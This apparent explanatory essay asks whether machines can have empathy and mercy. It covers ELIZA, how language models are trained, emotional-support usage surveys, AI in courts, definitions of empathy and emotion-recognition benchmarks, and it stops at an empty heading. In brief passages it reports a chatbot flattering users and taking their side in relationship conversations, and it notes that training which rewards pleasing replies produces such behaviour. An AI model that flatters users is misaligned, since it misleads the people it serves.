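# Can computers learn empathy and mercy?

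## Background: the attempt to give machines an understanding of feeling

Empathy is roughly the ability to understand what another person feels and to respond to it. Psychologists divide it into working out what someone feels, sharing that feeling, and caring about the person. Mercy is leniency towards someone in one's power, meant for that person's benefit. Engineers have worked on machine empathy, under various names, since the 1960s. Mercy is relevant because software now assists judges and other people who hold power over others.

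Suppose a woman types to a chatbot one evening that her father died on Tuesday and that she keeps picking up the phone to call him. She gets a reply that a friend could have sent word for word. It offers condolences, says that reaching for the phone is natural after so many years of calling him, and adds that she doesn't need to sort anything out tonight. It ends by asking what she and her father used to talk about.

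It is harder to tell whether the reply is empathic than whether it is fitting. Suppose the same words came from a friend whose own father died last year, or from a con man who wanted the inheritance. They would comfort the woman equally that evening. Yet people would call the friend empathic but not the con man, or they would say that he understood her perfectly well and did not care. So empathy seems to depend on the wording and also on what went on inside the sender, what the sender wanted, and perhaps what happens to the woman afterwards. To ask the same about a chatbot, one needs some idea of how it produced the reply.

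### How a chatbot comes to write such a reply

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Engineers then run enormous quantities of text through the model. At each point in the text, a training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. To use invented figures, an untrained model might give "Tuesday" a one in fifty thousand chance of following "My father died on", and a trained model might give it one in twenty. To write a reply, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text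 and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

The training text includes novels, advice columns and forum threads in which people reply to the grieving, so the model learns that words of comfort are likely to follow words of loss, without anyone writing a rule about bereavement. After this stage alone, the model is still poor at conversation. It may extend the woman's message instead of replying to it, or treat it as the opening of a short story.

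In fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as several thousand messages from distressed people, each with a reply from a skilled listener, and continue training the model on those examples alone. The arithmetic is much the same as in the earlier training, but it now adjusts the parameters so that the model responds more in the manner of the chosen replies.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by grading its replies, so it needs no example answer to copy. The system writes several replies to one message, a grader scores each one, and the training program makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts how people would rate the reply, or a model with written instructions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes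 Claude, had noticed that Claude took the user's side too readily in conversations about relationships. They had Claude write two replies to each of a set of made-up relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, flattered users in relationship conversations at half the rate of Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two versions, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop came from this training.

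Much therefore depends on the grader. If the grader rewards replies that please users, training will produce pleasing replies, which may or may not help a grieving woman.

### From ELIZA to the language model

ELIZA, the oldest system in this history, had no training of any kind. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the mechanism in full, with the stated aim of dispelling its magic. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword comes with templates that cut the sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling some of them. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that requires "you" and, somewhere after it, "me". The program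 keeps the words between the two, places "What makes you think I" before them and "you" after them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb, or with nonsense. If a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the highest-ranked one. If it contains none, the program prints a stock remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

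In Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, a user says her boyfriend calls her depressed, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. The program produced this condolence by filling a gap in a template, but people still responded to such lines. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, exchanged a few lines with it and then asked him to leave the room. When he suggested storing the conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

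Weizenbaum already had an explanation in 1966. His script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the client's words into questions, because such a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose. This assumption, which Weizenbaum insisted the speaker supplies, protects the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". He ran no experiment, and his anecdotes don't show how common the reaction was. But they do establish that people can feel understood by a program with no representation of sadness, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure machine empathy by asking users how they feel.

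ELIZA did not measure the user's emotional state. Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, made such measurement a research programme and gave the field its name with her book *Affective Computing* (1997). She used the term for computing that relates to emotion, arises from it or tries to influence it. Picard wanted machines to detect a user's feelings from the face, the voice and bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. She also argued that emotion is part of intelligent behaviour and not merely a disturbance to it, drawing on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with certain brain injuries had lost much of their emotional response and made ruinous decisions in ordinary life. She treated recognising, expressing and having an emotion as separate abilities, and a computer might have some of them without the others.

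Commercial software of those years was less ambitious. Pascale Fung, an engineer at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote in Scientific American's *How to Build an Empathetic Robot* that the first empathetic words from a commercial machine may have been "Sorry, I didn't hear you", which customer-service software used in the late 1990s.

Researchers spent the following decade on robots and animated characters that ran on hand-written rules. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews this work. A typical system detected the user's emotion or its cause, chose a response, and displayed it through a face, a voice or a gesture. Many designers based the choice of response on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that an emotion follows from a judgement about how an event bears on someone's goals. For example, a setback produces distress, or anger if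 it is somebody's fault. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had no language and responded with posture, tone of voice and facial expression. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, an animated character that processed video and speech in real time, did better with users than a control version with an expressionless face and voice.

A character called MAX showed both the appeal and the limits of such rules. MAX played a game against people and cheered when the human won. Players found this odd in an opponent, but the version of MAX without emotions irritated them most. When players were frustrated, a calming gesture from MAX reduced their negative feelings. "Be glad when the user is glad" is a reasonable rule unless the user is gloating, and a designer has to anticipate that exception.

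By 2015, learned components had begun to replace some of the hand-written rules. Fung's group recorded about ten hours of speech from students who answered twelve increasingly stressful questions in English, Mandarin or Cantonese, and trained an algorithm on the recordings. It recognised stress correctly 70% of the time, which Fung considered close to the accuracy of human listeners.

Researchers then began training systems to write replies. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang (2022), in *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, reviewed some forty studies and found that most had trained their systems on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. In 23 of the studies, the system first assigned the user's message one of 32 emotion labels. None estimated how strong the emotion was or built a profile of the user.

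Today's large language models mostly reply to a message without a separate sorting step. Lim and Yalçin grant that the results are impressive as language but see a loss, because the older systems offered more control and were based on an explicit theory of empathy. This loss matters when judging what such a system is doing, because nobody can point to a line of code behind the reply to the woman whose father died, the way Weizenbaum could point to the rule behind each of ELIZA's condolences.

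### Why the question has become practical

Many people now write such messages. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. In the same survey, the share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported on a RAND Corporation study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

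Other surveys give higher numbers, largely because they cover more uses or different people. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, put the share at 33% of 2,028 UK participants over a year, but it counted companionship and social interaction along with emotional support. Only 4% did any of this daily. The 31% that Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* is a share of regular users, not of the population. Counts of messages give lower figures. Relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, from the newsletter forklightning. The two kinds of figure are compatible, since a person who uses a chatbot for emotional support may send most of their messages about other things.

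People who turn to chatbots for mental health support may already be struggling. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had used a chatbot for this purpose in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. This kind of survey cannot establish whether low mood leads people to use chatbots or chatbot use affects their mood. The first seems likelier, and the researchers point to stigma and the cost of care as possible reasons people turn to chatbots.

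Many users also believe that AI understands them. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, and 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, while 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. The wider public is warier. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 39% of American adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% thought that they do more to help.

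The practical setting for mercy is the courtroom. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) describes a position statement in which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for artificial intelligence in England and Wales, accepted AI tools as support for judges but ruled out any that "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". A judge must review and approve every output. Courts there have piloted AI for transcription and document analysis, and Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Merken's *Un tribunal de Louisiane achète des serveurs d'IA* cites a survey of American judges by researchers at Northwestern University, in which 60% used at least one AI tool in their work.

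Discretion lets a judge be more lenient than the usual rule would suggest, so Birss has in effect reserved mercy for human beings. This separation may be hard to maintain in practice, because a machine can influence a decision without making it. If its summary of the case file leaves out that the defendant looks after a disabled child, the judge who relies on it has one less reason to be lenient.

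### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about machine empathy and mercy often go wrong because one person is talking about behaviour, another about inner process and a third about value to the recipient.

The question about behaviour is whether a system produces the replies or decisions that an empathic or merciful person would. Researchers can test this by having raters judge transcripts. The question about inner process is whether anything in the system amounts to grasping a feeling, sharing it, or wanting the other person's good. Lim and Yalçin imagine a robot that expresses sympathy about a bad day and a human who asks, "Do you really feel sorry?" More transcripts alone will not settle that, because very different processes can produce the same sentence. The question about value to the recipient is whether the bereaved woman is better off, that night and a month later, and whether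 it should matter to her that the system has never lost a father.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. ELIZA's behaviour was crude and its inner workings were well understood, yet some users valued their conversations with it enough to want them kept private. A con man can write a perfect letter of condolence and read his victim's grief correctly, yet leave her worse off. If a software error shortens a defendant's sentence, he goes home early without anyone having shown him mercy.

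## What empathy consists of

Psychologists divide empathy into cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern. Each closely resembles other states and abilities, which are easy to mistake for empathy in a person or a machine.

### The components and their neighbours

Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels and why, without having to feel it. Emotion recognition is narrower, because it only attaches a label such as "sad" or "angry" to a face, a voice or a sentence. If a woman keeps picking up the phone to call her dead father, "sad" is a correct label, but someone who understands her also sees that she does it out of habit and that every attempt reminds her he is dead. Theory of mind is broader than cognitive empathy. It is the ability to attribute mental states of any kind to other people, including beliefs and intentions. A person who realises that a colleague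 is mistaken about the time of a meeting is using theory of mind, even if neither of them feels anything about it.

Affective empathy means coming to feel something like what another person feels, because that person feels it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a stricter definition, which Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer gave in 2006. The observer's emotion must match the other person's and arise from observing that person's emotion, and the observer must be aware of where it came from. Without that awareness, it is emotional contagion. For example, a man might walk into a tense office and become irritable without knowing why. Because he thinks the irritation is his own, he won't try to comfort anyone.

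Empathic concern means caring about another person's welfare and being moved to help. It need not resemble the other person's emotion. For example, a woman whose brother is in a rage may feel only worry for him. Psychologists often contrast feeling *as* someone with feeling *for* someone, and many call the second "sympathy". But patients describe sympathy as pity from somebody who has not really understood them, and compassion as understanding joined to an effort to help, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026).

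Personal distress is also a reaction to someone else's suffering, but the distressed person mainly wants the bad feeling to stop. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues distinguished it from concern in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two rounds, while others had to watch to the end. The researchers told some participants that Elaine shared their values and interests, expecting this to increase their concern, and told the rest that she did not. When participants were free to leave, 91% of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to take the shocks, compared with 18% of those who thought she was different. When they had to stay, 64% of the second group offered. So people with little concern helped mostly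 when helping was the only way to stop watching. Each group had only eleven members, and critics have argued that even the concerned participants may have had selfish reasons, but the contrast is still the clearest demonstration of why the two states need separate names.

### Forty-three definitions

Psychologists have never agreed on which of these states to call empathy. In the review *Empathy* (2014, in print 2016), Cuff, Brown and colleagues collected 43 definitions by following references from key papers, then compared them clause by clause. They classed eight as purely about feeling, six as purely about understanding, and seventeen as both. They read only English and did not aim to be exhaustive, so these counts describe only the definitions they collected. The oldest sense of the English word fits none of these three categories well. Edward Titchener, who adapted it from the German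 *Einfühlung* ("feeling into") in 1909, used it to mean reading ourselves into objects.

The longest-running dispute is over whether empathy consists of understanding or feeling. Cuff and colleagues accept that one can occur without the other, but they want the definition of empathy to include feeling. They would use Carl Rogers's term "empathic understanding" for a teacher noticing that a pupil hasn't followed the lesson. Rogers was the therapist whose manner ELIZA imitated.

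Researchers also disagree about how closely the observer's emotion must match the other person's. Suppose a woman laughing with friends does not yet know that her father has died, and a man who does know feels sorrow for her. Under a definition that requires shared emotion, his sorrow is not empathy, because she is cheerful. It is empathy under the psychologist Martin Hoffman's definition, in which an empathic response suits the other person's situation better than one's own. Cuff and colleagues conclude that the observer's emotion should be similar to what the observer *believes* the other person feels. They argue that exact matching is nearly impossible to test and that people are sometimes wrong about their own emotions.

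A few of the definitions include helpful behaviour. Cuff and colleagues leave it out because someone may feel for a drowning stranger but stay on the bank for fear of drowning too, while a rescuer may jump in first and feel something afterwards. Leaving it out makes empathy harder to study in chatbots, since behaviour is what researchers can most easily observe.

According to the review, both sides are partly right on several other points. More than a quarter of the definitions describe empathy as an ability or capacity, which suggests that some people have more of it than others. But it also varies with the situation. In one study the review cites, violent men read their wives' thoughts and feelings less accurately than those of women they did not know. Empathy starts automatically, but people can dampen it by looking away or thinking about the situation differently. It also doesn't require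 another person to be present, since readers feel for characters in novels.

Based on these decisions, they define empathy as an emotional response that is similar to what the observer perceives and understands the other person to feel, and that the observer recognises as coming from outside themselves. They therefore treat cognitive empathy as a step towards empathy, and class empathic concern as sympathy instead.

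*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) divides empathy differently, into cognitive, affective and motivational parts, the last of which is close to empathic concern. Batson rejected the idea of parts in a 2011 passage reproduced in *Problems and Disagreements about Definitions*. He considered them separate psychological states that happen to share a name. Experiments can't settle a dispute about a name, but it matters a good deal whether researchers declare which state they are studying. Hall and Schwartz (2019) examined 393 studies in *Empathy present and future* and concluded that careless use of the word was holding the field back.

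### Four hard cases

A torturer who knows exactly what hurts has a lot of cognitive empathy, and it makes him better at torture. Cuff and colleagues make a similar point about psychopaths who manipulate their victims and businesspeople who undermine competitors. Few people would call the torturer empathic, which is a good reason not to use "empathy" for understanding alone.

Newborns tend to cry when they hear other newborns crying. A day-old baby has no idea what the other baby feels, or that the distress began with the other baby, so this is at most emotional contagion. It may be less than that, since crying is an unpleasant noise and a baby may cry because of the noise, as Ted Ruffman and colleagues pointed out in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* (2017).

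The calm surgeon is harder to classify. She understands that her patient is frightened but does not become frightened herself. She has no empathy while she operates by Cuff and colleagues' definition, but she may have a great deal by the definition usual in medicine. Howcroft and colleagues explain that in the 1950s and 1960s health care began to use "empathy" to mean understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, without sharing the feelings. The surgeon shows her concern through actions such as explaining the operation beforehand and checking on the patient in the evening.

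The friend who is too upset to help has the opposite problem. He understands what has happened, feels terrible and wants to help, but his own distress takes up all his attention, and the bereaved woman ends up comforting him. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) argues that counsellors and doctors need cognitive empathy partly because it helps them manage their own reactions.

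| Case | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Empathic concern | What else is going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer who knows what hurts | Yes | No | No | Uses the understanding to do harm |
| Newborn who cries with others | No | No, because the baby does not know whose distress it is | No | Contagion, or a reaction to noise |
| Calm surgeon | Yes | Little or none while operating | Yes | Keeps her own emotions under control |
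| Friend too upset to help | Yes, at least at first | Yes | Yes, but he cannot act on it | Personal distress |

These entries describe the typical version of each case. A torturer might wince and carry on, and a surgeon might be calm because she doesn't care. An onlooker could not always tell these people from the typical ones.

### Layers and brain systems

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that the newborn's response and the surgeon's belong to one structure. He compared empathy to a Russian doll. The core is a mechanism that he and the psychologist Stephanie Preston described in 2002. When an animal attends to another's emotional state, the perception automatically activates its brain's own representation of that state, which leads to mimicry and contagion. The next layer is concern for others, which requires some separation between one's own feelings and someone else's. De Waal's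 best-known example is the chimpanzee that puts an arm around the loser of a fight. The outermost layer is taking another's perspective, which lets an animal give help that fits the other's particular need. On this account, each outer layer grew out of the inner ones and still depends on them.

Zurek, in *Towards a More Precise Conceptualization of Empathy*, likewise separates basic processes, such as contagion and reading facial expressions, from higher-order ones. De Waal's model is mainly about how the layers of empathy evolved, and a layer that grew out of another may later work without it. The torturer, who has the outer layer but seems to lack the middle one, is therefore not necessarily a counterexample. De Waal's evidence from animals cannot settle whether something could have the outer layer without ever having had the core.

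If the components are distinct, damage to one should sometimes leave another intact. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which people with autism often had difficulty with cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, while psychopathic people showed the reverse pattern. Studies of brain injury also suggest that the components are distinct. *Two Systems for Empathy* (2009), by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, compared patients with damage in different parts of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the brain, had reduced emotional empathy, while those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle, had reduced cognitive empathy. Each kind of injury spared what the other impaired, so a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily explain the result. However, the researchers measured empathy partly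 by questionnaire, and brain injury may also impair people's ability to judge themselves.

Watching someone else in pain activates some of the brain regions that are active during one's own pain, which led to a further claim that people literally share pain. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues challenged this claim in *Somatic and Vicarious Pain Are Represented by Dissociable Multivariate Brain Patterns* (2016). Earlier studies had mostly identified which regions were active, but they examined the detailed pattern of activity across the brain. The pattern that predicted how much pain people felt from heat did not predict their reactions to pictures of injured hands and feet, and the pattern for the pictures did not predict their own pain. The pictures also engaged regions that psychologists associate with thinking about other minds. So two experiences can activate the same region but involve different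 processes, and what looks like shared feeling may include a good deal of understanding. Cuff and colleagues had already warned that feeling and understanding influence each other, since changing how people think about another person's pain changes how they feel about it.

### The components as tasks for a machine

An engineer needs to know what goes into a system, what should come out, and how to tell whether it worked. These differ for each component of empathy.

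Cognitive empathy requires a system to infer what a person feels and why, using what the person has said and done and any information the system has about the circumstances. It succeeds if its answer agrees with the person's own account. Psychologists call this agreement empathic accuracy, and they measure it by having two people talk, asking one what the other was thinking and feeling, and comparing the answer with the other's report. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no language-processing research that had used this method. Researchers more often compare the system's answer with a third person's judgment of the text, which is also a guess.

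Affective empathy takes the same input, but the output is a change in the system's own state, so a sentence about sadness is not enough. De Vignemont and Singer's conditions translate fairly directly into three requirements. Some internal quantity must move towards the other person's state, it must do so because of that state, and the system must keep a record of whose state it was. To show success, an engineer would have to find that quantity and show that altering it changes what the system does next. This would not settle whether such a state is a feeling, or whether empathy needs one.

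For empathic concern, the input is a person's situation and the actions available to the system, and the output is one of those actions. The system succeeds if its choices make the person better off, even when other choices would have earned it more praise.

Most engineering work aims instead for a reply that makes the reader feel understood. Howcroft and colleagues call this outward expression "artificial empathy" and use "computational empathy" for the processing behind it. The system receives a message and produces a reply, and success depends on how the recipient or a panel of raters judges that reply. A system could therefore succeed with all, some or none of the components of empathy.

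Other researchers build systems that measure empathy in people. According to *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023), a review since extended to May 2025, these systems usually take a text, a recording or a bodily signal and output a label or score for the person who produced it. In one widely used dataset, people read news stories about harm to others, wrote essays in response, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt each of fourteen emotions. The empathy score was the average for six of these, including "sympathetic" and "tender", and the distress score was the average for the other eight, including "alarmed" and "upset". A program trained on these essays learns to predict the concern that writers say they feel, but not whether they understood anyone.

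### Vague definitions in language research

Lahnala and colleagues found that many researchers had not specified any of this. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers on empathy, added some from elsewhere, and sorted 48 by how they defined and measured empathy. Eight papers gave no definition, and readers could not infer one from the rest of the text. In ten others, readers had to infer it from the design of the system, and ten more were vague or confused empathy with something else, such as sympathy or emotion recognition. Nineteen papers used a single rating that covered just the emotional side of empathy, and only eleven rated the cognitive side. Even researchers who had defined empathy carefully often measured only the emotional side.

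According to Lahnala and colleagues, much of this work assumed that an empathetic system understands a user's feelings and responds appropriately. In practice, the systems detected an emotion and replied in a matching tone. Human listeners often respond differently, and in one study that Lahnala and colleagues cite, they frequently met sadness and anger with questions. The paper also reproduces a counselling conversation with a man recovering from a heart attack, who says that he is probably being too careful and that pain scares him. The counsellor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." This shows that the counsellor has worked out where the fear comes from. The reply doesn't mirror or name an emotion, so a system built to match emotions would have no reason to choose it.

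A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) looked for practical effects of weak construct validity in 18 tasks from existing research on empathy in text. They trained a small language model on one task and then further on another, for all 306 ordered pairs. If the tasks captured a common ability, training on one ought to help with others. It rarely did, and it made performance significantly worse far more often than it improved it. How finely a task's authors had defined empathy, and how directly their labels corresponded to that definition, predicted the results better than dataset size or text similarity. Two of the paper's own authors rated those definitions, and the model was far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Still, the experiment gives some reason to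 think that datasets labelled "empathy" do not capture much of the same thing.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a later survey, reports that studies of language models increasingly score cognitive and affective empathy separately. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate definitions and instructions for cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy. But most of the 82 papers that Hasan and colleagues reviewed still treated empathy as one thing, and the most common label was "empathic" or "not empathic".

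Medical studies also measure empathy inconsistently. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that 14 of 15 studies had used unvalidated methods to measure it. One asked raters how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, another asked about "empathy or bedside manner", and a third asked about compassion. Howcroft's 2026 team is planning a review of what researchers in the field mean by "empathy", with results due in 2027. Meanwhile, by the team's count, submissions to the main preprint archive with "empathy" or a related word in the title or abstract rose from 42 in 2020 to 328 in 2025.

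Papers that name the components of empathy don't always define them the same way. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) defines affective empathy as sharing another person's feelings, and reports that language models scored below people on it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the ability to produce a response that suits the other person's emotional state, which chatbots do well. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) uses the term for the ability to understand emotions, which most psychologists would call cognitive empathy. The paper attributes this usage to Lahnala and colleagues (2022), but that paper defines emotional empathy as the observer's own emotional reaction. A reader who compared only the headline results could conclude that the same model has a great deal of affective empathy or very little.

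Asking users does not show which components of empathy an AI system has. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) had people rate AI systems on cognitive empathy, affective empathy and resemblance to a human being. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, placed all three in one group. The paper suggests that researchers could measure them together as "humanlikeness". This measure may describe users' impressions well, but researchers still need tests that separate the components.

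## Understanding what another person feels

Cognitive empathy is the easiest component of empathy to test because researchers can check a system's answers. Ideally, they compare the answers with the person's own account, but more often they use annotators' opinions or a psychological theory's predictions. Systems either classify the emotion from how a person looks, sounds or writes, or infer it from what has happened to the person.

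### Classifying faces, voices and text

Emotion recognition starts with a list of labels, such as joy, anger, fear and sadness. Developers collect thousands of examples, label each one, and train a program to predict the labels. In a photograph, the program locates the face, finds points such as the corners of the mouth and the inner ends of the eyebrows, and converts their positions into a probability for each label. Newer systems often learn directly from the pixels instead. In a voice recording, the program measures qualities such as pitch and loudness in slices of a few hundredths of a second, and in text it uses the words.

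Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, built a typical text classifier by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 16,000 tweets, each labelled with one of six emotions. On 60 sentences that three people had labelled by hand, the classifier matched the human labels 63% of the time. Excluding the "love" category raised its accuracy to 78%. But the three people all agreed on only 71.7% of the sentences, even though ChatGPT had written each one to express a particular emotion. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be cases in which people would disagree too.

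Understanding feelings from voices has been harder for models. *EmoS* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in models that process speech directly. On its two perception tasks, people scored 83.0 and 83.5, while GPT-4o-Audio, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 43.5 and 60.0. Over all ten tasks, people averaged 84.8 and GPT-4o-Audio 54.1. Random guessing would score 26.4, and one of the open models did no better than that.

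Even a classifier that always agrees with its human labellers may misjudge what people feel, because facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the Northeastern University psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviewed research on whether angry people reliably scowl, whether people scowl only when angry, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. On average, people scowled less than a third of the time when they were angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

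A program can detect every scowl and still be poor at detecting anger. Suppose a camera records an office worker at 1,000 moments, and she is angry in 100 of them. She scowls in 30 of those, and also in 45 (5%) of the other 900, because she is thinking hard or the sun is in her eyes. If the program reported anger at every scowl, 45 of its 75 reports would be wrong, and it would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

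More training photographs will not help a program recognise what people feel if the labels come from people looking at the faces, because the program will only get better at predicting what onlookers think. The European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition from faces, voices and other bodily data in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons, and its preamble lists much the same shortcomings. Defenders of the technology can reply that a scowl is still some evidence of anger, and that a program can combine it with the voice and the circumstances. Barrett and her colleagues do not deny that faces carry information. But defenders who make this reply accept that the face is not enough and that the program needs to know what is going on.

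### Inferring emotion from a situation

Appraisal theories offer a way to use that knowledge. They derive an emotion from how an event affects someone's goals. Suppose a company in Leeds offers the same job to Mira and Paul, who both live in Bristol. Mira has wanted this kind of work for years and would not mind moving. Paul applied to please his wife and wants to stay near his sick father.

The first step is to list each person's goals and give each an importance from 0 to 1. The next is to rate the offer's effect on each goal, from −1 if it obstructs the goal completely to +1 if it achieves it. In an example with invented numbers, Mira's career has an importance of 0.9 for her and staying in Bristol 0.2. The offer achieves the first goal and completely obstructs the second, so it is good news for her, with a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.7. For Paul, the career has an importance of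 0.3 and staying 0.8, so the offer is bad news for him, with a value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5.

The remaining steps determine which good or bad feeling it is. Mira thought she had little chance, so she is surprised as well as joyful. Paul had been dreading the offer, and his fear has come true. He sent the application himself, so he has nobody else to blame. If his wife had sent it behind his back, the value would still be −0.5, but he would probably be angry with her. He can also turn the job down, which makes the offer less frightening than an order to move. He then dreads the conversation with his wife instead.

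Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins set out the best-known rules of this kind in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). Their model, called OCC after their initials, derives 22 types of emotion from reactions to events, people's actions and objects. Other appraisal theories also consider how much control a person has over the situation. Lim and Yalçin mention OCC among the models that programmers have used, along with WASABI, which was used for the game-playing character MAX. WASABI combined appraisals with a mood that rose and faded over time.

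The method depends on knowing a person's goals. MAX's designers could assume that a player wants to win, but nobody can list in advance the goals of a stranger who types to a chatbot. Language models are more flexible because their training text describes many personal situations, such as having a sick father or a reluctant spouse. Explicit theories of emotion may not help them much. In *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model GPT-oss-120B labelled emotions in texts in eleven languages. It averaged 58.4 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 56.1 and 59.2 in two versions that followed theories of emotion. The better version's 0.8-point gain was smaller than the margin of error.

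### Emotional-intelligence tests with answer keys

Developers usually test purpose-built emotion systems on benchmarks closely related to the systems' own design, according to *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*. Language models can take the tests that psychologists wrote for people. In an early example, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. Test-takers describe in writing how characters would feel and earn more points for finer distinctions between emotions, which suits fluent writers.

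Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, ran a broader comparison with five multiple-choice tests. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks Alfonso's most likely feeling from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The answer key for that test is based on appraisal theory, which predicts relief because something he disliked has ended. Six models took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the models' results with the human averages that the tests' creators had published.

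| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
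| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts the test-taker would have after a setback at work | Theory of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What the test-taker would do about another person's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 76%, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 84%. The result is still striking, though these models are old by now, but the comparison favors them in some ways. The people in the original studies were mostly students. Adults recruited online averaged 69% when Schlegel and colleagues later gave them a short version of the STEM.

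Comparing models with people on the GECo Regulation test has another problem. People taking the test are supposed to report what they would think, not what would be best to think. Each item offers two helpful thoughts and two harmful ones, and choosing one of each earns half a point, so somebody who chose at random would average 50%. People averaged 56%. An honest person who tends to brood after criticism will lose points even if they know that brooding does not help. A language model has no such habit to report, so it can give the approved answer. Part of the gap between models and people on this test therefore comes from people reporting their habits rather than what they know would help.

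### Benchmarks from 2026

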